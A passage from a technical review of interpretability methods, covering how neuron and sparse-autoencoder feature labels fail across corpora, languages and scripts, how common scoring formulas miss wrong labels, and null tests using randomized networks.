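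Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three corpora, and a different one each time.

| Corpus | Sentences that most activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | reports of events, beginning with a date |
| Novels | a character takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

A researcher who had only one of these corpora would have had no reason to doubt the label. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. (Makelov and colleagues later used the same name for a different problem, with patching.)

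The study measured how common the illusion was by showing annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top-activating sentences for a neuron or for a random direction, or a random sample of sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
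|---|---|---|---|
| highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| highest activation of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora.

The result for random directions is as troubling as the change between corpora. If the top-activating examples for a random direction share a theme four times out of five, a shared theme is no evidence that a neuron is special. By contrast, randomly rotating the neurons in the image classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected removed most of the detectors. Either the networks or the tests may explain the difference, since Bau and colleagues measured overlap with annotated concepts rather than asking people to find a theme in ten examples.

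### Why the top sentences shared a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to where sentences lie in BERT's activation space. The four corpora occupy different regions, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but what they have in common depends on the corpus, so it doesn't establish what the direction represents.

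They distinguish three ways in which a network might store a concept such as mathematics.

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving that way leads to more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

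A label is justified for use on any text only if it names a global concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for such concepts using single words as stand-ins. They sorted the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of pairs showed one, but only 1.6 percent showed one in the same direction in all four corpora.

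About one in seventeen trends in a typical corpus was therefore global. Most of these are real, because only about 0.06 percent of pairs would agree in all four corpora by coincidence if the trends were unrelated. The words with the most widespread trends were common words such as "can", "is" and "are", which are not the kind of concept people usually look for.

Unusual sentences made the top-activating examples even less informative. The 1 percent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But excluding these sentences did not eliminate the illusion. The annotators also contributed to it, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

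The experiment is the closest thing to evidence about changed base rates, because the corpora differ greatly in how common each topic is. Questions about what a song means are rare in novels, so other sentences rank highest there. But the corpora also differ in style, length and grammar, and nobody varied the frequency of a topic while holding everything else fixed. The simplest reading is that all three labels for neuron 221 were wrong and described the corpora more than the neuron.

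### Whether a mixed corpus removes the illusion

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that the labels of some neurons may hold across corpora. They studied next-token neurons, whose outgoing connections closely match one token in the model's vocabulary. Such a neuron promotes that token when it fires, and should do so whatever the text is about. They also drew their examples from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing.

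In a sample of 50 sets of top-activating prompts, every set included text from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and most included text from three to five. A pattern that holds across several sources is less likely to come from the peculiarities of a single source.

The argument is good for these neurons, whose tokens Neo and colleagues read from the network's weights rather than from a corpus. It covers few others, since they selected only the 40 best-matching neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. They also concede that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. They did not study weaker activations.

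When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations of a BERT neuron in two corpora, the two ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, all ten values from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other, so if the corpora had been merged, the top ten examples would all have come from the same one. It is safer to collect top-activating examples from each corpus separately and compare them.

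### One language in two alphabets

A translation changes the words, the grammar and often the alphabet, so any of these could explain why a label fails on it. Karne changed only the alphabet by using Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without losing information, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order.

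Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, about a hundred each from news, instructional texts and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. A language model paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary. Each sentence also had an unrelated partner of similar length in the same language and script.

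The network was Gemma-3-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Google, and the SAEs had 16,384 features per layer. Karne first measured the overlap between the features active on two texts, dividing the number active on both by the number active on either.

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| alphabet (Serbian Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
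| language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| all three (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| all three, and the meaning too | 0.13 |

Active features overlap three times as much between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase as between English and Russian sentences on unrelated subjects. Some features therefore respond to meaning across languages, and Karne tested the labels of these features.

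A feature qualified for a sentence if it fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne then looked up the feature's label on Neuronpedia, which had labels for four layers, and used a language model to discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language, which removed a third of them. The remaining labels named subjects such as "diseases and conditions" or "political leaders". After this filtering, each layer had between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs of a feature and a sentence.

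If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it didn't.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses divided by Latin misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 |
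| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 |

Averaged over the two alphabets, the features missed Serbian 1.4 times as often as reworded English at layer 16 and about four times as often at layer 53. The gap between the alphabets also widened with depth. It was too small to distinguish from zero at layer 16 but clear in the other three layers and in every subject area.

Smaller models from the same family showed the same pattern. In the deepest layer tested of a 1-billion-parameter model, the features missed 54 percent of Serbian sentences and 6 percent of English paraphrases. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 33 and 10 percent.

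### What the Serbian misses show

The difference between the alphabets is the clearest available evidence that units can fail to generalize. The Cyrillic and Latin sentences have the same meaning and the same base rate for every concept, so neither a broad label nor a changed base rate can explain the difference. Karne suggests that the model saw too little Serbian Cyrillic in training. English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian of 6 to 7 percent, and Serbian of less than 0.3 percent. One estimate is that 70 percent of Serbian use is in the Latin alphabet. The order of the miss rates fits Karne's explanation, but Karne did not train models on different amounts of Serbian to test this.

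The larger gap between English and Serbian is harder to interpret. Features qualified only if they fired on the English original, which favors English paraphrases over Serbian translations. Karne therefore treats the gap as an upper bound. Karne also recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, where a translation may have a different word from the original, so a feature that fired earlier and then stopped counted as a miss. Neither problem affects the comparison between alphabets, because both Serbian versions had the same disadvantage and ended on the same word.

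Another problem is that the count of misses makes little use of the labels. It records whether a feature fires on several versions of a sentence, but not whether the label fits the sentence. Two labeling models led to almost the same ratio between the alphabets at layer 53 (1.35 and 1.36), but this is little evidence of the quality of their labels, since both pools came from the same features and sentences.

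Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92 percent of cases, the label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples, but the concept it named was present in only 58 percent of the sentences the feature had missed. Misses where the concept was present have different causes from those where it was absent.

In one case of the first kind, a feature labeled "mice" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about mice cured of diabetes, but not on the Cyrillic version. The label fits the sentence, so the feature failed. In another case, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic version. The label hardly fits that sentence in any language, so it left out part of what activates the feature, even though it described the top-activating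 examples well.

Roughly three in five misses thus count against the unit and two in five against the label. With 60 cases and one annotator, the first share could plausibly be from 46 to 70 percent. Some misses may also matter less than they seem to, because a related feature may have fired instead, as in feature absorption. Karne did not look for such features, and tested only Neuronpedia labels on Gemma models.

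### A living-room feature that ignores French

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure, found while testing whether SAE features make good classifiers. One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". In an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, feature 122774 had a label about mentions of living rooms. On English sentences its AUC, the probability that a sentence with the phrase activates it more than one without, was 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64; guessing would give 0.5.

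The researchers then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

AUC doesn't depend on how many sentences contain the phrase, so a changed base rate can't explain the drop. Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether their classifier, which combined several features, had relied on irrelevant ones. They had a language model rank the features by how relevant their labels were, then removed the least relevant features. On the living-room task, this raised the AUC on French by only 0.024, far less than the classifier had lost, so they concluded that the features themselves did not generalize.

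Classifiers trained on the model's activations often generalized better across such changes than classifiers trained on SAE features. The network therefore contains at least some transferable information that the SAE features do not capture.

One could also say that the living-room label was too broad, and that "the English phrase 'living room'" would have been accurate. Whether a label is too broad or the unit fails to generalize depends on whether a natural narrower concept fits the unit. Dart is such a concept, and so, arguably, is an English phrase. "Mice, except in some sentences in Serbian Cyrillic" is not a concept anyone would use, so the failure is better described as a flaw in the "mice" feature than in its label.

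A unit can also separate classes in new data that its label doesn't describe. Another feature distinguished places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". But one successful test doesn't justify relabeling a unit. A feature that fires mainly on periods and other punctuation separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a period. The label "AI-written text" would fail on a collection of carefully punctuated human essays.

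Features can miss inputs even without a change of language. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write texts similar to a feature's activating examples, and human judges could not tell the new texts from the real ones. Many features that seemed easy to interpret failed to fire on the new texts. The texts were based on the examples and not on a label, so these misses count against the features rather than their labels. Features in larger SAEs missed more on average, which fits the finding that absorption is more common there.

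### The same labels on chats, web text and biology abstracts

Changes of subject within English may be less damaging. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested existing labels for SAEs on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The labels came from a large collection of chatbot conversations. The test used three sets of 1,000 documents: a sample of the Pile, abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. A language model judged which documents had the property each label named, and the researchers compared these judgments with the documents on which the labeled feature fired.

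For the 70-billion-parameter model, the labels' F1 scores had a similar distribution on all three sets. The smaller model's scores were more spread out but also changed little between sets. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the features are "fairly robust to different domains" and that improving the scores will take deeper changes to SAEs than training them on a bigger model.

This result is encouraging for someone who wants to search English text with existing labels, but the test could not detect features that stop firing in a new domain. For each set of documents, the researchers sampled 100 features from those active in more than 10 percent of the documents, so a feature that had stopped firing on biology abstracts could not be in the biology sample. The test therefore shows only that labels of features that fire often in a new domain remain about as accurate there. A feature also counted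 as active if it fired anywhere in a document, which is easier than firing on the right token.

Other results from the same work suggest that a label's source still matters. When Jiang and colleagues used labels to search for texts with a given property, new labels written from the Pile and from chats improved the search on similar collections.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in other languages and in pictures

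Some features do carry over to other languages and to images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. One feature that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of it. The researchers also gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. In every example they show, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

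"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether the text that activated four Claude 3 Sonnet features fit their labels. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0, for text unrelated to the label, to 3, for text that clearly fit it. Strong activations nearly always matched the labels. Weak ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Activations of randomly chosen features also got higher ratings on average than those of randomly chosen neurons.

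Templeton and colleagues also used unfamiliar inputs to correct a label. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python, but it did not fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on division by zero, which involves no spelling mistake. After these tests, they described it as a feature for errors in code rather than for typos or Python.

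These results show that some features generalize very widely, but not how many do, because the researchers chose the four features for their straightforward interpretations, and a famous landmark is an easy concept to carry from one language to another. Templeton and colleagues also say they had trouble measuring label precision rigorously. Apart from the Wikipedia sentences, their ratings cover only inputs on which a feature fired. Karne counted inputs on which features failed to fire, so the two sets of results can both be right.

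Karne's own data support this. The unrelated partner sentences show how often a feature fires when the original content is absent, so we can calculate how much to infer when the feature fires and when it doesn't. The table gives the results for layer 53.

| | English paraphrase | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on the same content | 92.7% | 74.4% | 65.4% |
| Fires on an unrelated sentence | 5.5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
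| Firing multiplies the odds of that content by | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Silence divides the odds of that content by | 13 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The rates for unrelated sentences are imprecise, so the factors for firing are rough, but firing appears to be about as good evidence of the content in Serbian Cyrillic as in English. Not firing is much weaker evidence that the content is absent. Someone using such features to monitor Serbian conversations could take an alarm about as seriously as in English, but would have much less reason to be reassured by the lack of one.

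## Why the usual scores do not reveal wrong labels

The 300 neuron labels that Huang and colleagues found unreliable all had high simulation scores. A score depends on the inputs in its sample, and researchers usually choose samples that leave out most of the inputs that would expose a wrong label.

### A wrong label with a perfect score

Huang and colleagues show how this happens with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If a test covers both years equally, the label's precision is 0.5.

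The five top excerpts behind the neuron's simulation score all contain "2000", where the label correctly predicts firing. The label makes a wrong prediction only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share r of the corpus does, the probability of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − r)⁵ ≈ 5r

If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the mistake has no effect on the score in 99.95 percent of samples.

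A researcher adding random excerpts would need about 30,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of drawing one that contains "2001". Sampling only from excerpts that the label covers is far more efficient. Half of those would contain "2001", so a sample of ten would have about a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one.

The opposite mistake can go unnoticed too. Suppose the neuron also fires weakly on "pizza". The word won't appear in the top excerpts because the activation is too low, and it usually won't appear in the random ones because it is rare.

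Researchers still score labels on samples like this. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary language models with one designed so that few neurons fire at once. GPT-4o-mini labels 100 neurons from their top-activating text, then uses each label to sort 20 new excerpts, ten on which the neuron fires and ten on which it doesn't. Average accuracy was 0.87 for the sparse model and 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would give 0.5. This is reasonable evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe, but the label "2000 and 2001" would get a perfect score unless one of the ten inactive excerpts contained "2001".

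### Eighteen ways to compare two lists

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, worked out which scores have this weakness. They noticed that almost every published score compares two lists of numbers. The list a gives the unit's activation on each input, and the list c records whether each input fits the label, according to people, a model or an annotated dataset. Studies differ in where c comes from, which inputs they use, whether they score whole inputs or single tokens and pixels, and which formula compares the lists.

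Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 formulas, most of them from earlier studies. Three are easy to write down if a and c contain only ones and zeros:

label recall = Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ aᵢ

label precision = Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

overlap = Σ aᵢcᵢ / (Σ aᵢ + Σ cᵢ − Σ aᵢcᵢ)

The third is intersection over union, the score that Network Dissection uses. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on pets. Their six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the first three, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

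| Label | c | Label recall | Label precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" is too broad but has perfect label recall, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect label precision. Of the three formulas, only the overlap scores "pet" above every other label.

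People often check a label by looking at a unit's top-activating examples and judging whether the label fits them. This measures only label recall, P(concept | active), and only for the strongest activations. An input that doesn't activate the unit has aᵢ = 0, so it adds nothing to either sum in the first formula, and nobody has to look at it. Someone who checks the pet unit's top pictures will agree that they all show animals. The raters who found 71 percent of Network Dissection's labels descriptive did this kind of check.

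### Tests for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that any formula should pass. Both start with a unit and its correct label, then alter the label in a way that should lower the score. The missing-labels test changes a random half of the ones in c to zeros, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random zeros to ones until c has twice as many ones, which imitates a label that is too broad.

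They ran the tests on units from image and language models and on ideal units that matched their labels exactly. A formula passed if, in every test, the score fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90 percent of units. The table gives the percentage of real units for which the score fell.

| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Label precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
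| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Overlap | 93.6 | 99.8 |

The last five formulas are the only ones of the 18 that passed. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones, and a test with ten excerpts of each kind estimates roughly this.

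Most of the failures occur because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of a million inputs, with the same strength each time. A narrow label fits 500 of those inputs and no others, while a broad label fits all 1,000 plus another 1,000 on which the unit doesn't fire.

| Formula | Correct label | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
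| Correlation on all inputs | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation on 25 top and 25 random inputs | 1 | about 0.58 | 1 in 97.5% of samples |

Accuracy barely changes because all three labels correctly predict that the unit won't fire on nearly a million inputs. Correlation works well when computed over all inputs, but on a mix of top-activating and random inputs it almost never reveals that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why Huang and colleagues found poor labels among neurons with high simulation scores.

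They also tried the formulas on units whose function they knew, such as the neurons in a classifier's last layer, each of which stands for one class. They measured how reliably each formula scored correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88, when computed on all inputs. It reached only 0.66 when computed on top and random inputs, about the same as label recall.

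Oikarinen and colleagues consider their tests the minimum a scoring formula should pass. A formula that passes still needs suitable inputs, since a purely random sample may contain none that make the unit fire. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing one set of inputs that fit the label and another on which the unit fires. Many newer systems use only inputs that fit the label, so their scores favor narrow labels.

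### One label for many units

A label that predicts a unit's firing well may fit many other units equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labeled the features by hand using only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features share a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appears on 101 features.

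McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of N features takes log₂ N bits, which is 9.5 for 722 features. If a label appears on n features, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to tell which one it refers to. The average over all features is

Σ (n/N) log₂ n

where the sum runs over the different labels. This comes to 2.85 bits, as if each label left about seven features to choose from.

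The usual scores can't reveal wrong labels because they compare a label only with the firing of its own unit. McCann proposes a discrimination score that also uses other units. The score would compare each feature with eight others that fire on similar inputs. A judge model would receive the label and two texts, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only one of the similar features, and choose the text that fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well would score 0.5. McCann has not yet tried this on real labels and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary detection score.

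Several features can share a label and all deserve it. For example, a network may have features that detect plural nouns in several layers. When one of them fires, a researcher can still infer that a plural noun is present. But a claim such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" is ambiguous, because it could refer to any of the 101.

Some of the shared labels are still too broad. The experts noted that certain "plural nouns" features fire in algebra or in scientific writing, which the label omits. The 82 percent figure probably doesn't carry over to a typical SAE. The most common labels in the set mostly concern singular and plural forms, and McCann acknowledges that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual area.

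### Faults of the unit and faults of the labeler

A low score doesn't show whether the labeling model missed a pattern or the unit has no pattern to find. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people tell these cases apart. It shows a feature's activating examples next to labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Three researchers with interpretability experience used it to sort all 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2 9B into five classes.

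| Class | Source of the fault | What it means | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | unit | two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 0.1–0.3% |
| Noisy activation | unit | the activating examples have no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | labeler | the labels omit a shared form, such as a word ending | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | labeler | the labels omit a shared topic or tone | 1–4% |
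| Well explained | none | the labels describe what the examples share | 45–51% |

All three researchers counted most of the faults as faults in the units. A better labeling model would not fix those faults, but a better SAE might.

One pair of features shows why some faults don't appear in any single label's score. The first fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but seems to skip only "state". The second fires on "state". Each label can describe its own feature accurately, so only someone who compares the two will notice the odd boundary between them.

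The shares are rough estimates. Each researcher spent about two hours classifying only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier assigned the rest. To check the results, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labeled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers' judgments agreed with it moderately well (F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the classes), but the classifier's agreed much less (0.23 to 0.29). "Noisy" may also be the wrong label for some features. Kim and colleagues concede that polysemantic features, and features better described by their effect on the output, might deserve a class of their own.

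They also tried sorting the features by score alone. This classed 58 percent of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained and only 10 percent as noisy, while the researchers' results identified 67 to 87 percent as noisy. The comparison somewhat understates how well scores can work, because the cut-off for a good label was an average of only 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing would give. A stricter cut-off would have let fewer noisy features through, but would also have rejected more good labels.

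### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Another way to check a score is to apply it where there should be nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

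Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAE labels. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the network)
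- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

Each SAE learned from 100 million tokens of text, had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and allowed 32 of them to fire at once. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled 100 random features from each SAE. The model then read excerpts with some tokens marked and used each label to judge whether the marks showed where that feature had fired.

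The labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained one, across model sizes and layers. Only the control did much worse. Using ten times as much training text did not change this. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also tried tiny SAEs that reconstructed the activations poorly, and the labels for these SAEs still scored about as well.

Some of the labels for random networks are bad. One feature fired on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label began "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", and its label mentioned common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". Each feature can be described exactly by a few letters, but neither label gives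 that description.

### What a random network inherits from its input

It would be a mistake to conclude that labels for trained networks are therefore false. A random network still receives real text, and each token enters it as the same list of numbers every time. Heap and colleagues show with a small model why random weights needn't destroy this information. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

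Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions of the features z have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real layers are not this simple, but in other small experiments random layers seemed to preserve such structure or even make it sparser. The control fits this explanation, because a token in the control has no consistent embedding for the network to pass on.

If a feature of a random network fires on "Stark", a label saying that it detects "Stark" would be true. The high scores of random networks are therefore compatible with labels that claim only that a unit detects something or carries information about it. But they count against the idea that a high score shows what a network learned, because these networks had learned nothing. They also show that a high score is no evidence that a network uses a unit, since no later layer had been trained to respond to it.

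Trained and random networks differ in ways that the average score does not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in the random ones most features fired on only one or a few tokens. Random-network features that fired on more tokens tended to have labels that scored worse. Some features of the trained network fired on many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activation well.

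Bricken and colleagues saw much the same in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. The SAE had many features for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", but they could make little sense of the others. A good score for a label like "references to legal disputes" is therefore better evidence that the model learned something than the same score for a label that names one word, and an average over 100 features combines both kinds of score.

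In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, another let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start, and a third fixed the weights that determine what makes each feature fire. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, labels for the restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

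The restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal. In the first version, the SAE could learn when each feature should fire, and in the second, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. But the result shows that features can get well-scoring labels even if their directions are largely arbitrary. It is consistent with another of the team's experiments, which used artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency. Three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data.

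### Four failures and a null test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. All four apply to labels.

1. The estimate is unreliable. Another sample of excerpts, or another random seed, would have led to a different label.
2. No explanation of the permitted kind fits. A unit may have no accurate description that is a few words long.
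3. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. The researcher measured one thing and claimed another, for instance by measuring how well a label predicts firing and concluding that the network uses the unit.

For the fourth failure and some cases of the first, the paper recommends comparing each result with a null, meaning a version of the network that lacks what the researcher claims to have found. Researchers can randomize all the weights or only one block of layers, randomly rotate a layer's activations, shuffle the labels in the data, or use a copy of the network from early in training. Each tests something different. The random rotation that removed most of Network Dissection's detectors was a null of this kind, as were the random directions in BERT whose top sentences shared a theme.

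The test runs the same method on the real network and on B null versions, and computes

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 null versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Many null versions don't require retraining the network, so the test can take little compute even for a large model.

The paper tries this on linear probes. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomized copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training added to that.

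A third experiment shows how little the trained layers can add. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. This fell to about 38 percent after randomized layers and was somewhat higher than that after the trained ones. The difference between the two was statistically clear by the last layers, but most of what the probe found there was already in the embeddings.

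The same test would work for the average label score of an SAE, and Heap and colleagues' results suggest that many SAEs would fail it. It is harder to apply to a single label, because a randomized network has no counterpart to a particular unit. A researcher can only count the units in the randomized network whose labels score as high.

Null tests don't help with the third failure, which is the deepest according to the paper. In Huang and colleagues' example, "2000" and "2000 and 2001" fit the ten excerpts equally well, and both would beat any random network. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits, or adding tests for which they make different predictions. Here, one excerpt containing "2001" would be enough.
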